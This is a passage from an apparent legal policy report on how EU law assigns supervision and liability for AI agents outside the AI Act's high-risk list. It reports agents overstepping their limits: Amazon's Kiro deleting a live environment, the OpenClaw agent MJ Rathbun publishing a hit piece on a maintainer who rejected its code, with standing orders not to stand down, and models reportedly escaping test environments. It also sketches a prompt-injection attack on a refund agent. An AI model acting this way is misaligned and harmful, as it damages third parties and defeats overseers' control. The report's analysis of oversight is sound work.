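| System provider | Have safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 (Article 5) | Prevent, with some monitoring | Only for this kind of misuse |
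| System provider | Disclose that the agent is AI and mark generated content (Article 50) | Inform | No |
| System provider and deployer | Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Prevent | No |
| Deployer | Avoid using the agent for banned practices (Article 5) | Prevent | No |
| Deployer | Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Inform | No |
| Private user | None as a deployer | None | No |
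| Market surveillance authority | Evaluate an agent that appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights (Article 79) | Prevent further harm | No, it acts once it has reason to suspect a risk |

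## Duties and liability under other EU laws

The AI Act classifies an agent by its intended purpose, but most other EU laws apply based on what the agent does. Nannini and colleagues match common agents to these laws by asking which data an agent processes, which products it connects to, where it publishes, which sector it works in and what harm it can cause. They advise providers to start by listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

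The refund agent's inventory would include names, addresses and order histories, so data protection law applies. A coding agent that developers install on their laptops may handle little customer data, but it counts as a software product under cybersecurity law.

| Law | Which unlisted agents it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Agents that process personal data | Since 25 May 2018 |
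| General Product Safety Regulation | Agents inside physical consumer products, but probably not pure software | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Agents that financial companies use | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Agents sold as connected software or inside connected devices; purely online services may fall outside | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, the main duties from 11 December 2027 |
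| Revised Product Liability Directive | Agents supplied commercially, including online | To products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

### Data protection

The GDPR places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the refund agent, the controller is the shop, because it decides to use its customer records to handle complaints. A software firm that runs the agent for the shop is normally a processor, meaning that it handles the data on the shop's behalf. A model provider that receives customers' messages only to generate the agent's next step is normally a processor too.

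Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives the most detailed guidance on agents in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The controller must manage the new risks an agent creates, document where the data goes and establish the role of every outside service involved. Adding an agent changes the nature of the processing, so the AEPD expects a new round of risk management even if employees previously did the same work with the same data. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish and Dutch authorities stated in February 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not relieve the organisation using it of responsibility.

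Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR gives the user of an unlisted agent a continuing duty to control risks, and an authority can enforce that duty before anyone suffers harm. The duty covers risks to the people whose data the agent processes. If a shop's refund agent pays false claims all weekend, the shop loses money but has not necessarily mishandled anyone's data.

### When data protection law requires supervision

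The GDPR has no general rule that a person must watch an agent. It requires security measures appropriate to the risk, and for some agents the appropriate measure is human supervision. The AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", which security engineers first developed for web browsers. Under this rule, an agent should not do all three of the following without human supervision:

- process input that the organisation does not control;
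- access sensitive information;
- take actions automatically, such as sending an email or changing a record.

The refund agent does all three, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customer records and makes payments. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to send back other customers' addresses. The agent needs all three abilities to do its job, so under this rule the shop would have to supervise its actions.

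This is the closest any general EU law comes to a duty to supervise the refund agent. It is still a recommendation by one national authority, which describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity and a starting point for analysis. The shop could argue that it reduced the risk in another way, for example by letting the agent open only the current customer's order. But if the shop ignored the rule and the agent leaked customer data, the shop would struggle to show that its security was appropriate.

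The AEPD also suggests making actions reversible, providing routes for escalating problems, setting hard limits on the number of steps an agent can take, and requiring human supervision of the tools with the greatest impact. It lists shifting all responsibility to a human supervisor as a threat in itself, so a shop could not satisfy the guidance by having one employee approve the agent's actions and blaming that employee for every mistake.

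Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

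Refusing a €45 refund is probably not significant enough in itself. The AEPD says an effect can be significant if it is prolonged or permanent, considerably changes someone's circumstances or choices or, in extreme cases, excludes or discriminates against them. Permanently closing a customer's account on suspicion of fraud would be more likely to qualify. A customer might also argue that refusing a refund required by consumer law has a legal effect, whatever the amount.

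Even where Article 22 applies, the shop needs someone to review contested decisions, which is a different job from monitoring the agent's work. On the bad weekend the agent approved every claim, so the claimants had no reason to contest its decisions.

An organisation must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks and safeguards, before starting processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The AEPD does not consider one necessary for every agent, because the need depends on the agent's type and use. If an assessment already exists for the work, the organisation should review it when it introduces the agent. It might conclude from the assessment that the agent needs supervision, or that the agent should have access to less data.

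### Agents that process no personal data

Nannini and colleagues expect the GDPR to apply to almost all agents, since names and email addresses appear in prompts, documents and logs. An invoice agent, for example, processes the names of suppliers' employees. An office agent that reads email may also fall under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications.

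Some agents don't process personal data. The AEPD mentions a group of agents that look for anomalies in stock market data and check one another's results. A coding agent might maintain software that controls the temperature of a warehouse. If it shut down the cooling and spoiled the goods, the GDPR would not apply, however large the loss.

When an agent handles personal data only incidentally, the GDPR protects only that data. The coding agent's logs might contain the names of the developers who instruct it. Their employer would have to secure the logs and limit how long it keeps them, but those duties would not require the employer to check the agent's changes to the cooling system.

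### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software expected to connect to a device or network. This includes a coding agent sold as an editor extension or a command-line tool. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that customers use only through a website may not be covered. An agent's provider could therefore have different cybersecurity duties depending on whether customers install the agent.

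The duties fall on the manufacturer, which for an agent will usually be its system provider. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and, within 24 hours, any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design secure products and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

Manufacturers may have little time to apply the technical standards. The standards bodies are due to deliver 13 general standards on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the main duties begin. Nannini and colleagues found no standard planned specifically for AI agents, and the general standards do not address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

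These rules would help if an attacker used prompt injection to make a coding agent delete a database, but much less if the agent deleted it because it had misunderstood a task. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Cyber Resilience Act can require protection against attacks but cannot require that an agent cause no harm in normal operation.

### Product safety

The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe. Recital 166 of the AI Act calls it a "safety net" for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk, so it might cover the harm that cybersecurity law misses.

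Nannini and colleagues doubt that this holds for software-only agents. The regulation's definition of a product does not mention standalone software, whereas lawmakers expressly included software in the Product Liability Directive at around the same time. They conclude that the regulation probably does not cover agents that are not part of physical consumer products. The recital does not contradict them, because it refers to AI systems related to products and cannot extend another law's scope.

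A kitchen robot that uses an agent to plan recipes would therefore come under the regulation. The refund agent would not, because it is pure software and its provider sells it to businesses. The coding agent that deployed a faulty update to a pharmacy's prescription software would also fall outside the regulation. An authority that found the coding agent dangerous but compliant with the AI Act probably could not use general product safety law against it either.

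### Rules for particular sectors

DORA requires banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial companies to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their technology suppliers. If a bank used the refund agent to handle complaints about card payments, the software firm could become one of those suppliers. The bank would then pass many of its requirements on to the firm by contract. European financial supervisors can directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Nannini and colleagues report that the supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025.

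Companies in essential or important sectors, such as energy and healthcare, have similar duties under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. The law firm Steptoe notes that these companies may need to include agents in their cybersecurity risk management. These rules make it harder for a bank or an electricity company to leave an agent unmonitored, but they don't apply to an ordinary online shop.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

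Under product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) extends this rule to software, including software used online, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product under the directive, and neither is open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial agent can still be liable for defects in that software.

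A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand can therefore be liable without fault. A shop that only uses a branded agent is not its manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the agent.

**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some misuse, its cybersecurity and its ability to learn after release. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The refund agent's provider could not escape liability by arguing that language models are unpredictable. A warning would not make an otherwise defective agent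 safe either.

Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by proving that a defect arose after the sale. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the new Product Liability Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes this as a move away from judging a product strictly by its state when it went on sale.

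This matters for agents because providers update them often. If the pharmacy's coding agent became dangerous after its provider switched to a new model, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

The model may also be a defective component, and an injured person could then claim from both the model provider and the system provider. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the component must have caused the product's defect, and the product's manufacturer must have controlled the component's integration. A model that generates dangerous commands could meet this test, but the model provider might argue that the agent's instructions or tools were at fault.

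Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. Another defence is that the product left their control against their will. Soares reports that the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori asks how this would apply if an AI system escaped from a test. Would it be enough for the company to say that it did not want the escape, or must someone examine what the company did to prevent it?

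The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, the injured person need only show that it is likely. The injured person does not have to explain how an AI system works internally to qualify for this help, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

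Under the directive's recitals, a product should also be presumed defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. This would help someone injured by a high-risk agent without logs, but rarely someone injured by an unlisted agent, because the AI Act's logging duty does not cover such agents.

### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property or the loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property that someone uses only for work, but it excludes any data that someone uses for work, even if they also use it privately. A freelance photographer could claim for a laptop she used for both work and family life, but not for photographs she also used in her business.

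Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data, does not trigger liability on its own. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't either, though other laws may provide compensation for them.

| What happens | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The refund agent tells a customer that her cracked kettle is safe to use, and it scalds her | Possibly, because this is personal injury, but the provider may argue that the advice was only information |
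| A coding agent's faulty update leads a pharmacy to give a patient the wrong medicine | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused an injury |
| A personal assistant deletes the only copy of a family's photographs | Yes, for material loss such as the cost of recovering them |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | No, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| The refund agent pays false claims all weekend | No, because the shop is a company and has lost only money |

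Nannini and colleagues describe a financial agent that relies on outdated data and recommends selling an investment, and treat the client's loss as a case of strict liability. This is hard to reconcile with the directive's recitals, which exclude pure economic loss. The client would probably need to claim under contract law or financial regulation.

For unlisted agents, the limit on which losses the directive covers matters more than the rules on proof. Many of these agents handle money, documents and business data, so their most likely failures cause losses that the directive leaves out.

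### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had begun, while 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany then published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

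If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite it. Even in states that meet the deadline, the 1985 rules will continue to cover older products. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two sets of rules will apply alongside each other for about ten years.

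National rules will still differ. German courts, for example, will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. Someone injured by an agent could therefore seek records from the model provider while suing only the system provider. A third party can refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption of defect.

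In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, for example against a company that used an AI system carelessly. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving such claims to national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026, October) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

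Italy has already gone further on its own. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight if this endangers life or safety, but only for high-risk systems.

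### Contracts that an agent makes

Contract law covers many of the financial losses that product liability law excludes. It is mostly national, so the details vary by country. In the traditional legal sense, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. An AI agent does not qualify because software has no legal personality, but courts can treat its messages as statements by the company that uses it.

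Suppose the shop's purchasing agent orders 1,000 kettles instead of 100. The supplier receives the order through the usual account, sees nothing odd and ships the goods. The shop will usually have to pay, even if it had told the agent never to order more than 200, because the supplier could not see that instruction. The result may differ if the supplier knew of the mistake or should have noticed it, for example because the order was for 100,000 kettles. National laws vary on when a company can cancel a contract because of its own mistake and whether it must then compensate the other side.

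If the refund agent promises an honest customer a refund and a €20 voucher, the shop will probably have to honour both. Someone who tricks the agent into promising a free television has a much weaker claim, because they know the shop did not intend the offer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling concerned negligent misinformation and does not bind European courts, but they would probably reject that argument too.

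The shop can in principle demand repayment from the people who made false claims on the bad weekend, because it never owed them the money, but few shops would sue 300 people for €45 each.

Whether the shop can recover the money from the software firm depends largely on their contract, which may exclude such losses. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. A contract could also require the shop to check payments daily or the firm to monitor for unusual patterns. Either term would give an unlisted agent a named supervisor, but the parties could choose not to include one, and an outsider could not usually enforce it.

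### Whether liability can replace a duty to supervise

Liability gives companies a reason to supervise their agents even where no law requires it. There is a reasonable case for relying on it, because a shop knows its refunds better than any legislator and can choose the cheapest effective safeguard, such as a daily limit on payments. Product liability also gives providers a reason to monitor their agents after sale, since they can be liable for failing to provide safety updates.

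Suppose the shop could pay someone €500 per weekend, or €26,000 a year, to watch the refund agent. A weekend with 300 false claims would cost the shop €13,500, so supervision would pay for itself only if it prevented about two such weekends a year. The shop might sensibly decide against supervision and have the software stop all payments after the twentieth identical complaint. As long as the shop bears the loss itself, there is little reason for the law to overrule that decision.

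The argument is weaker when other people bear the loss. If a coding agent takes a booking platform offline, hundreds of small hotels may lose a day's reservations. They cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, and national laws differ on whether someone can recover pure economic loss without a contract. Even hotels with a valid claim may find it too small to pursue. The company deploying the agent can then leave much of the harm out of its calculation.

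Liability law also doesn't establish in advance who should monitor an agent. In the pharmacy case, the patient might sue the coding agent's provider for a defect and the pharmacy for carelessness. The provider might have assumed that the pharmacy tested every update, while the pharmacy assumed that the provider monitored its agent. A court could decide that the pharmacy should have assigned someone to check, and other pharmacies might learn from the judgment, but only after the patient was harmed.

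Insurers could close part of this gap by requiring supervision as a condition of cover. Nannini and colleagues report that traditional insurers are instead excluding AI risks broadly, while specialist insurers cover only narrow ones.

Finally, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability would have the least effect where an accident would do the most damage. For example, a small software firm whose coding agent runs in a thousand pharmacies could cause damage far beyond its assets. The Product Liability Directive's recitals acknowledge that liable companies may be insolvent and let member states set up compensation schemes for victims. Such a scheme would help injured patients but give the firm no additional reason to monitor its agent.

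## Whether anyone is responsible for watching the agent

In December 2025, a coding agent reportedly interrupted part of Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours. Two months later, another agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Neither agent did work listed in Annex III, so the incidents help show who must watch an unlisted agent, who can stop it and who pays for the damage. This section applies current EU law to both incidents, as if it had governed them and the postponed high-risk duties had already begun.

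### The Amazon outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a system that customers used. According to The Standard's summary of the report, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS never published its internal review, so the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

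Amazon calls the incident "extremely limited". It affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argues that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denies that a second incident affected AWS, although The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed one involving another Amazon coding tool.

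Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a regional outage, but the *Financial Times* reported an interruption to only one system, and Amazon said the interruption affected only one service in one region.

The *Financial Times* and Amazon disagree mainly about whether to call the December incident an AI failure or a user error; in either case, somebody had given the agent too much access. In the newspaper's article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, though they normally would. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

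Under the AI Act, Amazon was both Kiro's system provider and its deployer. Kiro fell outside the Act's high-risk categories, because using a general coding tool on a cloud service does not make it high-risk. Amazon had to support its engineers' AI literacy, but it did not have to assign anyone to watch the agent.

The NIS2 Directive comes closer to making someone watch the agent, because it requires cloud providers to control access to their systems. Those controls should catch a misconfigured role. But Amazon could comply by giving Kiro narrow permissions, even if nobody watched it work.

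The engineer could have interrupted Kiro, and Amazon could have revoked its access. An unnamed senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The company that supplied Kiro's model could perhaps have cut off access to the model, but probably had no way of knowing anything was wrong.

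Amazon presumably paid for the repairs. A business customer that lost money because it could not see its cloud costs would have had to rely on its contract, since the Product Liability Directive does not entitle companies to compensation.

If Kiro had been high-risk, Amazon would have had to specify oversight measures as its provider and apply them as its deployer. Letting the agent run with excessive permissions and no competent overseer could then have been a breach, and an authority could have investigated it. But Amazon would probably not have had to report a 13-hour failure of a cost-reporting tool as a serious incident, so the authority might still have learned about it from a newspaper two months later.

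### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes a post in which he explains that coding agents were sending open-source projects large numbers of poor contributions. Matplotlib had therefore begun to require that new code have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes.

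In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post criticising him (Willison, 2026).

In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had reserved the task to help beginners learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making anyway. The agent's attack was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

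The agent acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was running autonomously, but a person could still have told it to retaliate.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator claims to have sent the agent replies of five to ten words with "min supervision". When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally but kept it running for at least six days after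 the attack.

The agent's standing instructions were in a text file that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator did not know when certain lines had been added or changed. On this account, the operator was not supervising the agent's actions or its instructions.

Nobody has verified the operator's statement. Shambaugh, the target of the attack, informally estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. If the operator ordered the attack, this is a familiar case of one person using a tool to defame another. Oversight raises harder questions if the agent acted alone.

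### Who had to watch the OpenClaw agent

The AI Act would have required very little of anyone in this case. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no model provider could see everything the agent did. Even a provider with a complete record would probably not have had to treat an attack on one volunteer as a systemic risk. The open-source exclusion covers OpenClaw's developers, except for any transparency duties.

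The operator was apparently running a private experiment, so the Act's exclusion for personal use would probably free them from a deployer's duties. The operator was arguably also the system's provider, because they configured the agent and put it into service for their own use. That would give them some duties under Article 50, but no duty to supervise an agent outside the high-risk categories.

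The agent identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which may have been enough to satisfy Article 50(1). It did not say whom it was acting for, but only the Commission's non-binding guidelines call for that. The ban on manipulation probably does not apply. The agent tried to shame Shambaugh into accepting its code, but he could still make an informed decision and did not change his mind.

Data protection law would have required more. The GDPR also excludes purely personal activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice held that this exclusion does not cover publishing personal data on the internet for an indefinite number of people. The agent researched Shambaugh and published what it wrote about him, so its operator was probably a controller, with a duty to manage the risks to him.

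That duty might still not have required supervision, even under the "Rule of 2" that Spain's data protection authority recommends. MJ Rathbun read messages from strangers and published posts automatically, but the rule calls for supervision only if an agent can also access sensitive information. The operator had put MJ Rathbun on an isolated machine with its own accounts, away from their personal data. If the agent had no other sensitive information, it could have run unsupervised and still satisfied the rule. The rule is designed mainly to prevent data leaks, and an agent can defame someone without access to sensitive information.

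The operator could have shut the agent down at any time. Each model provider could have blocked the operator's account, but the operator could have switched to another provider's model. GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, could have suspended the agent's account. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must deal with notices about illegal content but has no general duty to look for it. Shambaugh could close the agent's request to change his project's code, but he had no control over the agent's blog.

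Shambaugh also spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he believes most people would have been less prepared. National defamation law might entitle him to compensation, but he would first have to identify the operator. The Product Liability Directive would not help, because it does not cover damage to someone's reputation.

### What agent makers do voluntarily

Two incidents are too few to show how the makers of agents usually behave, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents, using public information up to 31 December 2025. It started with 95 candidates and selected general-purpose agents that could act with little supervision and either attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. It excluded agents that only write code. Of the 30 agents, 12 were chat applications with tools, 13 were business platforms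 and five mainly operated browsers, computers or phones.

Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and similar sources, and at least one other person checked every entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments.

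| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| Detailed records of its actions available to users | 10 |
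| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |

Most of these companies document a stop control, which suggests they provide one even where Article 14 does not apply. Customers probably want to be able to stop an agent, whereas publishing poor test results could put them off. The four agents without a documented stop control were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The figures cover only what companies had published, so some of these agents may have a control that the researchers could not find, and some companies may run safety tests but keep the results private.

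A stop control can also be of limited use. On some business platforms, a customer can stop an agent only by stopping all agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. If a shop used such a platform, stopping its refund agent over a suspicious series of payments might also stop its delivery and invoice agents. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, could not easily intervene until the agent had finished its task.

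On six of the business platforms, an agent could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and finish without human involvement. HubSpot required approval of actions by default, but its customers could let automatically triggered agents run without it. On platforms like these, the customer usually decides whether anyone oversees the agent. Staufer and colleagues add that the platform cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

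These products may have changed since the end of 2025. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required such disclosure for many of them in the EU. The Act has not introduced a similar requirement for unlisted agents to have stop controls or published safety tests.

### The claim that existing rules are sufficient

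The European Commission considers the Act's definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents" but calls its regulatory considerations preliminary. It says the AI Office is monitoring developments and will consider strategies for addressing agents' risks "if need be". The Office has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

Kiro and MJ Rathbun were clearly AI systems, so the claim about definitions is correct for both incidents. But a system can meet the Act's definition without anyone having a duty to supervise it, so the Commission's statement does not settle whether the Act's duties are adequate.

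In September 2026, after several advanced models had broken out of test environments, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, as Soares reports. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal to slow the development of frontier AI, so it would be unfair to read the remark as a claim about every office or coding agent.

Other people Soares interviewed thought the powers existed but had doubts about using them. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the AI Office to receive more political support, staff and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that a company can shut down one model and switch to another. He thinks regulators should ask which powers can prevent further incidents, and suggests they might restrict a model's internet access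 until its provider fixes the safety problems.

More staff at the AI Office would have made little difference to Kiro, because nobody had a duty to watch it. If one model had been restricted, the OpenClaw operator could have switched to another. The Commission has better grounds for confidence about the dangers its model rules address than about ordinary failures of agents outside the high-risk categories.

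### The many-hands argument

Gardhouse and colleagues blame the "many hands" problem, in which no company has a complete view of an agent's risks or full responsibility for them. They argue that the companies closest to the user may need technical means to monitor the agent and override its actions, as well as information from suppliers.

They are particularly concerned about toolmakers. An agent's ability to cause harm can depend on tools from companies that are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. MJ Rathbun used GitHub's command-line tool to submit code, post comments and publish its blog. GitHub's software carried out each step that led to the attack, although GitHub did not design the agent or choose its instructions.

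Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about regulated activities such as financial services. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but want the law to take account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential or fail to recognise a risk they have created. Other risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact.

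The many-hands argument fits the OpenClaw incident better than the Amazon outage. OpenClaw's developers, GitHub and several model providers each controlled or saw only part of what the agent did. But the operator could have watched all of it and shut the agent down. Fragmented responsibility helps explain why nobody else stepped in, but not why the operator let the agent publish posts about a real person without reading them first.

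In the Amazon case, one company built the agent, employed the engineer, set the permissions and ran the system that failed, so it was clear who could have prevented the outage. Because of Kiro's purpose, the law imposed no duty to supervise it, and that would still have been true if Amazon had made every part of it.

This limits the many-hands argument more than it refutes it. Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are high-risk and also use a model with systemic risk, where several companies may have duties but lack the information to fulfil them. They also argue that classifying systems by intended use can miss dangerous agents, and this criticism applies directly to Kiro.

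### Light duties as a deliberate choice

The absence of a duty could also be deliberate. Recital 26 of the Act calls for rules that match the intensity and scope of the risks. Lawmakers chose a limited list of high-risk uses and, in Article 95, encouraged voluntary codes for everything else. They could have added agents later in the Digital Omnibus, but they postponed the high-risk duties and relaxed some others.

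There are good reasons for this approach. Companies use agents for many minor tasks, and supervision costs money. A small firm would have little reason to use an invoicing agent if it had to pay someone to check every invoice. Data protection, contract and defamation law still apply when something goes wrong.

The Amazon outage, at least as the company describes it, supports this view. The damage was small, Amazon bore much of it, and the company introduced peer review without being ordered to. A legal duty to supervise every coding agent would have cost far more than the outage did. The argument is weaker if the same permissions could have exposed a more important service, because the loss would then have been small partly by luck. The public cannot judge this without seeing AWS's internal review.

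The OpenClaw incident is harder to defend as an acceptable result. The operator had no customers to lose and could stay anonymous, while a stranger suffered the harm. The operator could also have let the agent write code freely but spent a few minutes reading its blog posts before they were published. Even so, this does not mean hobbyists should have the same duties as companies that sell recruitment software. A supporter of light duties could reasonably argue that defamation law would be enough if victims could identify the operator.

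It is also doubtful that lawmakers made a deliberate choice about agents in particular. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that highly capable autonomous agents appeared after the Act was drafted. The drafters certainly chose the list of high-risk uses deliberately, but they could hardly have weighed the risks of agents like MJ Rathbun. The Digital Omnibus is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because everyone involved knew about agents by 2026 and it still doesn't address supervising them. But its purpose was to simplify and delay existing rules, so lawmakers may simply have left the question for later.

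### Agents with and without an overseer

The AI Act did not require anyone to watch either agent. At Amazon, an engineer was still responsible for the work, an approval step was on by default, and the company could change the agent's permissions, but these safeguards failed. The OpenClaw agent, by contrast, had an operator who received its messages and had chosen not to supervise it.

The Index also includes browser agents whose users may be watching but unable to intervene, and business agents that may have an overseer at one customer but not at another.

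| Agent | Is anyone overseeing it in practice? | Can that person stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro at Amazon | Yes, but the engineers reportedly let it work without intervention | Yes |
| MJ Rathbun | No, the operator mostly told it to respond on its own | Yes, by shutting it down |
| A browser agent without controls during a task | Possibly, if the user is watching | Not easily until it finishes |
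| A business agent that starts when an email arrives | Depends on the customer | Usually, but sometimes only by stopping other agents too |

If a company already has someone overseeing its agent, a legal duty would mainly make that oversight harder to abandon. At Amazon, a wrong permission setting removed the protection of the default approval step. A company can also drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders may not find out until the agent causes damage. A legal duty would let an authority check whether the safeguard still worked, but it would also create paperwork for companies that already supervise their agents well.

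If nobody is overseeing an agent, the law would have to name someone and give that person a reason to comply. This is fairly easy for the refund agent, since the shop has a registered address and controls the payment account. It is much harder when the operator is an anonymous hobbyist who runs open-source software with models from several companies. A duty to supervise would have had little effect on MJ Rathbun's operator unless someone could also have traced the agent to them.

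## Proposals that work within the AI Act

Several researchers want the EU to deal with agents through tools already in the AI Act: technical standards, guidance from the AI Office and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Standards and guidance would mostly explain duties companies already have. Of the three, only extending Annex III would require someone to oversee an agent that is unlisted today.

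| Proposal | Who would have to do what | Legal step | Does it reach unlisted agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that address agents | Providers of high-risk systems would learn how to meet existing duties | The standards bodies finish their drafts and the Commission approves them | Only if a company follows them voluntarily |
| AI Office guidance on agents | Providers of models with systemic risk would get clearer versions of existing duties | The AI Office publishes guidance | Only through the model inside the agent |
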